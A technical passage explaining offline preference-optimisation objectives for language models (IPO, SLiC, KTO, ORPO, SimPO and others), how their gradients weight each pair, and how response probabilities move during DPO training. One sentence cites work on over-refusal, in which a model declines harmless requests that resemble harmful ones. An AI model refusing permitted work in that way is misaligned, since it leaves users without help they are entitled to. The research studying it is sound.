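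The target applies to each pair separately, and a policy usually cannot meet all the targets at once. Azar and colleagues trained small policies on three responses, where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. DPO always converged to a policy that produced only A. IPO sets a target of 1/(2τ) for all three gaps, but they cannot all meet it because the gap between A and C equals the sum of the other two. With τ at 1 and a uniform reference model, the least-squares compromise gives A a probability of 45%, B 32% and C 23%.

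IPO's loss rises when the gap exceeds the target, even when the chosen response is far better and a larger gap would be right. The proof also assumes that both responses come from the same distribution, which is false for datasets that pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's. IPO doesn't solve the problem of responses missing from the data either. Azar and colleagues show that if μ never produces a response that the reference model can produce, infinitely many policies minimise the loss. Their experiments used at most four possible responses and no language model.

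### The hinge loss and the generalised family

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, reached a fixed target by another route at about the time DPO appeared. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) applies a hinge loss, which is zero once the chosen response leads by a margin δ:

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) + \log \pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

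The last term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on a target response. It keeps the policy near the SFT model without a second copy of the model in memory. The target can be a human-written example or the best of several samples from the SFT model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that the margin δ can also increase with the difference in score between the two responses.

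SLiC's hinge loss uses raw log-probabilities instead of ratios to a reference model. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, the loss fell as expected but the summaries kept getting longer. The checkpoint they selected averaged 41 words, against 24 for the SFT model. Training on ranked samples from the SFT model converged reliably. Zhao and colleagues suspect the summaries grew longer in the first case because many of those in the human dataset came from other models.

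DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC all fit one template. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat each pair as a classification problem in which the model has to identify the winner. The natural measure is the share of pairs it gets wrong, but this is hard to minimise by gradient steps because it changes in jumps. Statisticians have long replaced it with smoother functions f, and each of these gives a preference loss:

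$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta h)\big]$$

| f(z), with z = βh | Preference loss | Early restraint, relative to IPO |
|---|---|---|
| log(1 + e^(−z)), logistic | DPO | 0.5 |
| (z − 1)², squared | IPO, with β = 2τ | 1 |
| max(0, 1 − z), hinge | SLiC, without its fine-tuning term | Not defined |
| e^(−z), exponential | New | 1 |
| max(0, 1 − z)², truncated squared | New | 1 |
| 1/(1 + e^z)², Savage | New | 0.5 |

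The table's version of SLiC uses the log-ratio gap, so unlike the original it needs a reference model. Raheja and Pochhi call this family of losses ΨPO, but Azar and colleagues' Ψ transforms a win rate, while f transforms the log-ratio gap.

The last column comes from an approximation. Near the reference model, where h is small, every smooth f behaves like

$$f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[h] + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[h^2]$$

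The middle term rewards a larger gap and the last one penalises it, as in IPO. The strength of the penalty is given by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. DPO should therefore need about twice the β of IPO for the penalty to be equally strong at the start of training.

The approximation fails further from the reference model. In Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the squared and truncated squared losses did best with β near 1 and the others with β near 10. The shape of f at large gaps can explain this difference, but the ratio cannot, because it is the same for the exponential and squared losses. The squared loss pushes an excessive gap back down, while the exponential and logistic losses let it keep growing, though ever more slowly. Comparing two losses at the same β therefore puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

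Tang and colleagues also compare the penalty on h² with the KL penalty that it replaces. The two have the same gradient, except that the KL penalty's is averaged over the policy's own samples and the squared penalty's is averaged over the dataset's, whichever f is chosen. The two penalties moved together while the policy stayed close to the reference model, but diverged as it moved away.

### KTO: labels on single responses

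Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer without showing the user a second. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which can learn from this feedback. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains.

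KTO takes the log-ratio of a single response, r = log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), and compares it with a reference point z₀:

$$\ell(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases} \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

DPO compares a preferred response's log-ratio with that of the rejected response. KTO compares a response's log-ratio with the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio over everything the policy might generate. Training makes no progress if it raises a good response's log-ratio so crudely that the divergence rises by as much.

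Computing z₀ exactly would require samples from the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a batch with another prompt's response, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and set the average to zero if it is negative. The estimate is biased but takes only one extra pass through the model. The training program treats the estimate as a constant when computing the gradient.

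The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the good examples carry between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones, setting λ_U to 1 would put λ_D between 10 and 15. Their 7-billion-parameter Llama model outperformed a DPO model trained on the full pairs even when they discarded up to 90% of the good examples. Both weights default to 1, which removes the loss aversion that the method's name suggests.

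A developer who already has pairs can use them for KTO by labelling the preferred response in each pair as good and the rejected one as bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the assumption behind these labels naive. A rejected response may be only slightly worse than an excellent one, yet KTO will treat it as bad, whereas DPO would use only the fact that it was the worse of the two.

KTO also handles disagreement differently. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A. DPO's optimum has an implicit reward margin of 0.405, so with β at 0.1 it multiplies A's relative probability by about 58. If the reference model made B more than 58 times as likely as A, B remains the likelier answer. KTO counts A as good in 60% of its examples and as bad in 40%. With equal weights and a fixed z₀, A's expected loss is

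$$0.6\,(1 - s) + 0.4\,s = 0.6 - 0.2\,s, \qquad s = \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$$

which falls as A's log-ratio rises, without limit. KTO thus keeps favouring the majority's choice, an advantage if the minority labels are errors. If they reflect real differences between people, KTO discards the size of the majority, which DPO would have preserved.

The loss flattens when r is far from z₀ in either direction, so very hard examples have almost no influence on the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects against mislabelled examples but can also prevent KTO from learning from difficult, correctly labelled ones. They suggest a lower β and more passes over the data if the model underfits.

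### ORPO: preference learning during fine-tuning

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) questioned the need for a separate preference stage. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model only on the chosen responses from Anthropic's human-feedback data, the log-probabilities of the rejected responses, which are dialogue on the same subjects, also rose.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a penalty for the rejected response to the SFT loss. It first averages a response's log-probability over its |y| tokens, which gives a typical probability per token:

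$$p(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(y \mid x)}$$

For a response whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, p is 0.215 and the odds are 0.27. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

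Hong and colleagues used a ratio of odds rather than a ratio of probabilities because they wanted a mild penalty. Suppose p is 0.5 for the chosen response and training has to bring the logarithm of the ratio to 2. The rejected response's p must then fall to 0.07 with a ratio of probabilities, but only to 0.12 with a ratio of odds. A harsher penalty during fine-tuning risks suppressing ordinary words that appear in a rejected response.

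ORPO needs neither a reference model nor an earlier SFT stage, and each pair takes two passes through a model instead of DPO's four. But the loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The fine-tuning term also teaches the model to imitate every chosen response, which does harm if the chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes. Hong and colleagues found that repeatedly sampling the same prompt produced more similar answers from their ORPO models than from DPO models. For the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, the average similarity between answers was 0.89, compared with 0.80 after SFT and DPO. ORPO's answers to different prompts were less alike than DPO's.

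*RainbowPO* (2024) compares ORPO with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which also combines SFT with a contrast between the two responses. CPO uses the DPO formula without the reference model and does not average over tokens.

### SimPO: average log-probability and a margin

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) criticises DPO because its implicit reward differs from the quantity that guides generation. The reward depends on both the trained model's probabilities and the reference model's, but the trained model generates text using only its own. The paper's DPO model gave the rejected response a higher average log-probability in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

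Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) therefore uses the average log-probability as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_{\text{chosen}}|} \log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_{\text{rejected}}|} \log \pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Averaging matters because longer responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities, and the loss has no reference model to cancel this effect. If the chosen response is the longer one, a loss on totals has to inflate the probability of long text to rank that response first. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the model wrote long, repetitive answers. An earlier method, RRHF, also uses average log-probabilities, but with a hinge loss. It trains on lists of responses ranked by a reward model (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference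 Optimization*).

The target margin γ resembles IPO's target, but IPO's loss rises once the gap passes the target, while SimPO's continues to fall. The overfitting argument therefore also applies to SimPO. The margin only increases the gap needed to reach any given loss. For one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the best settings were β = 2 and γ = 1.6. To reach that margin, a typical token of the chosen response must be 2.2 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one.

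Removing the reference model also changes how the loss treats pairs on which raters split evenly. DPO's loss for such a pair is lowest when the policy keeps the reference model's probability ratio between the two responses. SimPO's is lowest when their average per-token log-probabilities are equal, even if there was good reason for the original model to assign one of them a much lower probability.

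In Meng and colleagues' tests, SimPO cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% by dropping the reference model. They note that DPO can match the memory saving if the program runs the reference model's passes separately. SimPO also adds a setting to tune, γ. Raising γ improved how well the reward ranked unseen pairs, but past a certain point the model's answers got worse. SimPO has no KL term and relies on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but accept that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

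Length can also enter the loss while the reference model stays. R-DPO adds α(|y_chosen| − |y_rejected|) to DPO's implicit reward margin, so a longer chosen response needs a smaller log-ratio gap for the same loss. Length-normalised DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_{\text{chosen}}|} \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_{\text{rejected}}|} \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

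The developers of Tulu 3 used this version for their released models.

### Ties and unreliable labels

Developers often discard pairs without a clear winner. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, cite Llama 3 and Qwen2 as examples. They find that adding near-ties to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse, so they replace Bradley–Terry with older models that assign a probability to ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, the chance of a win is σ(d − α), where d is the implicit reward margin and α is the smallest difference that a judge can notice. SimPO uses the same shifted logistic function. With α at 1.1, two equally good responses tie half the time. Training on a pair labelled as a tie moves its margin towards zero. With this change, adding ties no longer damaged performance.

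Soft labels address the overfitting problem more directly. If a share ε of labels is likely to be wrong, the developer can train on a mixture of both possible labels:

$$-(1 - \varepsilon) \log \sigma(\beta h) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-\beta h)$$

This loss has a finite minimum at βh = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is an implicit reward margin of 2.2 when ε = 0.1. Another correction subtracts the second term instead of adding it, then divides the result by 1 − 2ε. Averaged over random label errors, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. But on a single label it falls to minus infinity as the margin grows, so it can make overfitting worse. The Savage loss in Tang and colleagues' family never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of any one mislabelled pair.

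### The objectives side by side

The main objectives all date from 2023 and 2024. Raheja and Pochhi's 2026 table of preference-learning methods contains no newer loss for fixed datasets. Recent work tends to adapt existing losses. *MDPO* (2025) builds on SimPO for mathematical reasoning, and *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

| Objective | Preference model | Reference model | Length normalisation | Data required |
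|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Bradley–Terry | Yes | No | Pairs |
| Length-normalised DPO | Bradley–Terry, with rewards per token | Yes | Yes | Pairs |
| IPO | None; uses average win rates | Yes | No | Pairs, with both responses from one distribution |
| SLiC-HF | None; ranks by log-probability | No | No | Pairs and target responses |
| KTO | Prospect theory, applied to single responses | Yes | No | Responses labelled good or bad |
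| ORPO | Logistic function of the log-odds ratio | No | Yes | Pairs whose chosen responses are worth imitating |
| SimPO | Bradley–Terry with a target margin | No | Yes | Pairs |
| DPO with ties | Rao–Kupper or Davidson | Yes | No | Pairs, some labelled as ties |

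## What the gradient takes from each pair

At the start of training, DPO, IPO and the hinge loss on log-ratio gaps all move the policy towards the chosen response in a preference pair and away from the rejected one. They differ in the size of the gradient step, which depends on how far the policy has already separated the two responses.

### The weight and the direction in DPO

For one pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(βh), and its slope with respect to the log-ratio gap h is −βσ(−βh). The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's two log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of h. The chain rule then gives

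$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma(-\beta h)}_{\text{weight}}\,\underbrace{\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)\big]}_{\text{direction}}$$

Training subtracts the gradient, so each step moves the parameters along the direction in brackets. The weight is the probability of the opposite label under the policy's implicit rewards. It is 0.88 at an implicit reward margin of −2, 0.50 at 0 and 0.12 at 2, so a pair at −2 has about seven times the weight of a pair at 2.

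The margin measures change from the reference model, not which response is more probable. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one. If training reduces that ratio to 10 and β is 0.1, the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.39, although the policy still gives the rejected response a much higher probability.

Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of the method without the weight can cause the model to degenerate. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) split the pairs into three groups by weight and measured how much each group contributed to the model's final answers. They conclude that the weight mainly prevents overfitting, by reducing the influence of pairs the policy has already learned, and that it adds little information about which pairs are most useful.

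### How other losses weight the same pair

The table gives the slope of three losses at three log-ratio gaps, with β and τ both set to 0.1. A negative slope means a gradient step widens the gap.

| Loss | h = −20 | h = 0 | h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.088 | −0.050 | −0.012 |
| IPO | −50 | −10 | +30 |
| Hinge on the log-ratio gap | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

IPO's slopes are larger throughout because of how the loss is scaled, and a lower learning rate can offset that, so slopes are best compared within each row. IPO's target gap is 5 at this setting, so at a gap of 20 it narrows the gap, with a slope three times as steep as the one that widened it at the start. The hinge loss keeps its full slope up to a gap of 10 and has none beyond it. DPO still widens the gap at 20, with about a quarter of its initial slope.

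The losses also differ on pairs that move in the wrong direction. IPO gives a pair at −20 five times its starting weight, and the multiple keeps growing with the error. DPO's weight never exceeds 1, twice its starting value. A few mislabelled or very hard pairs can therefore dominate an IPO batch more easily than a DPO batch. KTO limits their influence further because its loss flattens for very hard examples.

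SimPO has no reference model, so its weights differ between pairs from the first training step. With β at 2 and γ at 1.6, a pair has a weight of 0.83 if its responses have equal average log-probabilities, 0.40 if the chosen response's average is higher by 1, and 0.97 if it is lower by 1.

### The first step

Because DPO training normally starts from the reference model, every margin is zero at first and every weight is one half. For N pairs, the gradient is

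$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^{(i)}_{\text{chosen}} \mid x_i) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^{(i)}_{\text{rejected}} \mid x_i)\big]$$

This result is exact. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, checked it on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Across a twentyfold range of β, the average size of the first gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2%.

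The formula does not include the quality gap between two responses. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that a pair's initial weight is therefore the same however far apart its two scores are. Pairs can still differ in influence because the bracketed difference is larger for some than for others.

At h = 0, IPO and the hinge loss on log-ratio gaps give all pairs equal weight, as DPO does. The choice of pairs therefore determines the direction of the first gradient, and the choice among these losses affects only its length.

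In a log-linear model, the log-ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model is a weighted sum of the response's features, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that the gradient direction for a pair is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The following invented dataset has four pairs and two features.

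| Pair | Difference in correctness | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of all four | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Average without pair 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

With all four pairs, the first step mainly rewards correctness. If only pair 2 is removed, the first step rewards length more than correctness. Real training programs average the gradient over a batch of perhaps 128 pairs, so the first step follows a noisy estimate of the dataset's average direction.

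### How a pair changes the answer to another prompt

The same gradient determines what a step does to text outside the pair. Take any response z to any prompt x′. For a small change in the parameters, the change in its log-probability is approximately the inner product of that change with the gradient of log π(z | x′). An inner product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results, so it is positive when the vectors point in broadly similar directions. Substituting the DPO step for one pair gives

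$$\Delta \log \pi(z \mid x') \approx \eta \beta\, \sigma(-\beta h)\, \big\langle \nabla \log \pi(z \mid x'),\; \nabla \log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x) \big\rangle$$

To first order in the learning rate η, training on a pair raises the probability of a response z if z's gradient is more closely aligned with the chosen response's gradient than with the rejected one's. The error in this approximation is of order η². z need not share a subject, or even a word, with the pair. Methods that select pairs by their gradients or for a hidden trait make use of this.

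Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of a training step on a model's predictions into three parts: the model's current probabilities, the push from the loss, and a kernel that measures how similarly the model treats two inputs. In their example with handwritten digits, a step that trains a network to label one image as a 4 also makes it more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4, but barely affects its answer for a dissimilar digit. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this breakdown to over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It covers only the first token of the answer, to keep the analysis manageable.

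The formula also describes how pairs affect each other. Write g for the direction of a pair, that is, the gradient of its log-ratio gap. A step on a batch of n pairs changes the gap of pair i by

$$\Delta h_i \approx \frac{\eta \beta}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma(-\beta h_j)\, \langle g_i, g_j \rangle$$

The pair's own term contains the squared length of g_i, so it can't be negative, but the terms from other pairs can be. If those outweigh it, a step can narrow the pair's gap even though the pair is in the batch. At the first step, pair A changes B's gap by exactly as much as B changes A's.

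### When both responses move the same way

Widening the gap does not guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, apply the first-order formula to the pair's own responses. With g_c and g_r for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and C = ηβσ(−βh), the changes are

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}}) \approx C\big(\|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r \rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_{\text{rejected}}) \approx C\big(\langle g_c, g_r \rangle - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

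The inner product appears in both expressions, so the change for each response depends on the other response. These invented values show the three possible outcomes, with changes in units of C.

| ‖g_c‖² | ‖g_r‖² | Inner product | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | +4 | −4 | +8 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

If the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses are equally long, their inner product can't exceed their squared length, so the chosen response's probability never falls and the rejected response's never rises. Both probabilities fall when the rejected gradient is longer and the two gradients are well aligned. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, which fits the drops in chosen probabilities measured during DPO training.

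Adding an SFT term for the chosen response multiplies g_c by a larger factor than g_r. In the second row of the table, a factor 25% larger is enough to stop the chosen response's log-probability from falling. It also weakens the push against the rejected response, whose log-probability falls by 2.75 instead of 4.

### Shared tokens and near-identical responses

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is too. If both responses in a pair begin with the same words, those tokens have the same context and therefore the same gradients, which cancel exactly when DPO subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's. A pair in which both answers open with "I'm sorry, but" therefore provides no direct signal about whether to open that way.

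After the first difference between two responses, even identical tokens don't cancel exactly in the gradient, because their contexts differ. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ in a single token in the middle. In their simplified model, which adjusts the token scores directly, one DPO step leaves the probabilities of the chosen response's earlier tokens unchanged, raises the probability of the token that differs and lowers the probability of every token after it.

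The fall happens because the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives a token's log-probability a larger gradient when the token is less likely. Suppose there are only two possible tokens at a later position, and the shared one has a probability of 0.8 after the chosen text and 0.6 after the rejected text. The downward push from the rejected copy is then twice as strong as the upward push from the chosen copy. The chosen copy's log-probability falls by 0.08 per unit of step size, while that of the chosen response's differing token rises by 1 if its two versions started out equally likely. Thirteen such shared tokens are therefore enough to make the whole chosen response less likely.

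This result assumes that the shared ending is more probable after the chosen text than after the rejected text. If the two probabilities are swapped, the shared token rises by 0.16 instead. When Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets, the log-probability of the chosen answer rose for one-word answers and fell further as the shared ending grew longer, as their theory predicts.

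*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a one-word chosen answer can lose probability when the rejected answer is similar. A language model computes a hidden state, a vector that represents the text so far, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of the hidden state with that token's vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

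| Token | Vector | Initial probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.1 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.3 | +1 | +1.5 |

The hidden state moves by −1 − (−2) = 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but both become less likely and "Yes" becomes more likely. Subtracting two similar vectors removes what they share, here their negative meaning, and the remainder can point towards the opposite answer.

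Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen response always becomes more likely in the one-token case, but they freeze the hidden state and train only the token vectors. The example above freezes the token vectors and trains the hidden state. A full training step changes both, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger in a given model.

### Where a downward push sends probability

Ren and Sutherland describe the squeezing effect, another way for unrelated text to gain probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step pushes down only the last one. Its score falls, and each other score rises in proportion to that token's current probability. After rescaling, only the token that was already the most likely gains probability. The log-probabilities change by +0.17, −0.33, −0.44 and −1.52 per unit of step size.

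At the first token where the two responses differ, the upward push on the chosen response cancels this side effect because it acts in the same context. Later tokens have different contexts, so the cancellation is incomplete. Ren and Sutherland show that the side effect is strongest when the rejected text is already unlikely under the policy. This is more common with offline pairs than with on-policy ones.

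### Response length

DPO multiplies the gradient of every token in a pair by the same β and the same weight, even though some tokens produce much larger gradients than others (*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026). Each token adds one term to the gradient, so a 300-token response contributes 30 times as many terms as a 10-token one. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) attributes part of DPO models' wordiness to this imbalance.

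The number of token gradients in a sum is only a rough guide to their combined influence. If 300 token gradients were unrelated, their sum would be about 17 times as long as one of them, and if they all pointed the same way, it would be 300 times as long. Razin and colleagues found that hidden states, which largely determine these gradients, tend to be aligned. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between the hidden states of different responses were positive.

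They turn this into a measure of how likely a pair is to lower its chosen response, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With H_c and H_r for the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \|H_c\|^2$$

Yuan and colleagues make the same comparison with full gradients instead of hidden states. A longer rejected response adds more positive terms to ⟨H_c, H_r⟩, so in pairs with high scores the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one.

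Pairs of longer responses also lose weight faster, given the same change per token. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-ratio of each chosen token by 0.05 and lowers that of each rejected token by 0.05. A pair with 300 chosen and 100 rejected tokens then has a log-ratio gap of 20 and a weight of 0.12, while a pair with 30 chosen and 10 rejected tokens has a gap of 2 and a weight of 0.45.

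Length-normalised DPO removes both effects. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, adopts it for this reason and sets β to 5 because averages are smaller than sums. But normalisation also stops shared openings from cancelling. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200, each token in a shared opening is weighted by 1/100 in the chosen average and 1/200 in the rejected one, so the step makes the opening more likely. The effect reverses when the chosen response is longer.

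### Flipped labels

Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the direction of its gradient. At the first step the weight is one half with either labelling, so the flipped pair contributes exactly the opposite gradient and, to first order, has the opposite effect on every response to every prompt. A correct copy and a flipped copy of the same pair therefore cancel completely at that step.

If a random share ε of labels is wrong, the expected first gradient points the same way as with clean labels but is only 1 − 2ε times as long. With 10% of labels flipped, it is 80% as long, and at 50% it is zero. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because they change the gradient's direction as well as its length. If judges mislabel mainly the pairs whose better answer is short, the errors push the model towards longer answers.

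The symmetry ends as soon as the policy changes. Once the margin on a correctly labelled pair reaches 2, a flipped copy has a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88, while the correct copy has a weight of 0.12. If one label in ten is wrong, the opposing gradients cancel at a margin of 2.2, the same as with soft labels. At that margin, each flipped copy has nine times the weight of a correct copy, which offsets the correct copies being nine times as numerous. DPO therefore weights errors heavily late in training, because it weights a mislabelled pair in the same way as a correctly labelled one that the policy hasn't yet learned.

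### Beyond the first step

The gradient formula is exact throughout training, but all pairs have equal weight only at the start, and the inner products describe only small steps. One pass over the Tulu 3 mix for the 8B model takes about 2,100 steps. By the end, the weights have spread out, and the average direction depends more on pairs that the policy has not separated. The gradients have also changed, because they depend on the current parameters.

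Ren and Sutherland extend their one-step analysis to longer runs by assuming that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest some caution about this assumption. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on UltraFeedback and, every 1,000 steps, took the inner product between the training gradient and the gradient for the finished model's own answers to a separate set of prompts. The combined DPO step moved the policy towards those answers throughout training. Early on, the chosen responses drove this movement and the rejected ones partly offset it, but later the rejected responses contributed most of it. A calculation at the first step would therefore have predicted the overall direction correctly, but not the later roles of the chosen and rejected responses.

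Long runs also change what β does. In theory, a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model, but it also shrinks every gradient. Kruzhilov trained the Qwen3 model at several values of β with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The final divergence peaked at 0.83 per token with β at 0.002 and was lower on both sides, at 0.54 with β at 0.01 and close to zero for the smallest values. Kruzhilov explains this by supposing that training effectively stops once the slope βσ(−βh) drops below some small level c. The gap at that point is

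$$h = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{c} - 1\right)$$

for β above 2c, and it is largest when β is about 4.6c. Below 2c, the slope is too small from the outset and the policy never gets going.

Most developers use an adaptive optimiser such as AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. This cancels much of β's effect on step size, although Kruzhilov still saw an effect when β was very small. It also changes the update's direction. On its first update, the optimiser moves nearly every parameter by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Flipping all the labels still reverses that update, apart from any weight decay, but the effects of separate pairs are no longer additive, because removing one pair can change the sign of a parameter's average gradient or leave its update unchanged. An accurate prediction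 then needs the inner product with the optimiser's actual update instead of the raw gradient.

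## Experiments that track response probabilities during training

Suppose the log-probability of a chosen response falls from −10 to −14 during DPO training, while that of the rejected response falls from −12 to −30. If the run started from the reference model, the log-ratio gap has grown from 0 to 14. With β at 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.220, even though the chosen response has become 55 times less likely.

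Razin and colleagues named this likelihood displacement, which occurs when the average log-probability of a dataset's chosen responses falls even though the loss has improved. Displacement is benign if the probability shifts to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones. The two responses in the example began with only about 0.005% of the total probability between them, so what a user notices depends on how training changes the probabilities of the model's other possible responses. Researchers therefore track the probabilities of other responses as well as those in the pair. Most of the detailed measurements date from 2024 and come from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

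### How the chosen response and its neighbours move

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from either Anthropic's human-feedback data or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and random strings of words.

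During SFT, the chosen responses became steadily more likely. During DPO, every type of response tracked became less likely, but at speeds that reflected the preference labels. Chosen responses lost probability more slowly than their paraphrases, rejected responses lost it faster than theirs, and paraphrases of rejected responses lost it faster than paraphrases of chosen ones. The models had learned to separate better answers from worse ones, even in wordings they had never seen.

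*DPO-Shift* (2025) later found the same pattern on a held-out test set, where the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses dropped sharply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes a related problem in models that take images as well as text, and traces it to rejected responses that the model already separates easily from the chosen ones. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

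### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland found that much of the missing probability had moved to the model's most likely next tokens. They added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position in a chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses by less, from −130 to −90.

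The rise fits the squeezing effect, which favours the most likely token. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training, since the most likely tokens may not form a good answer. However, many experiments train for only one epoch rather than eight, so the rise is probably smaller in ordinary training.

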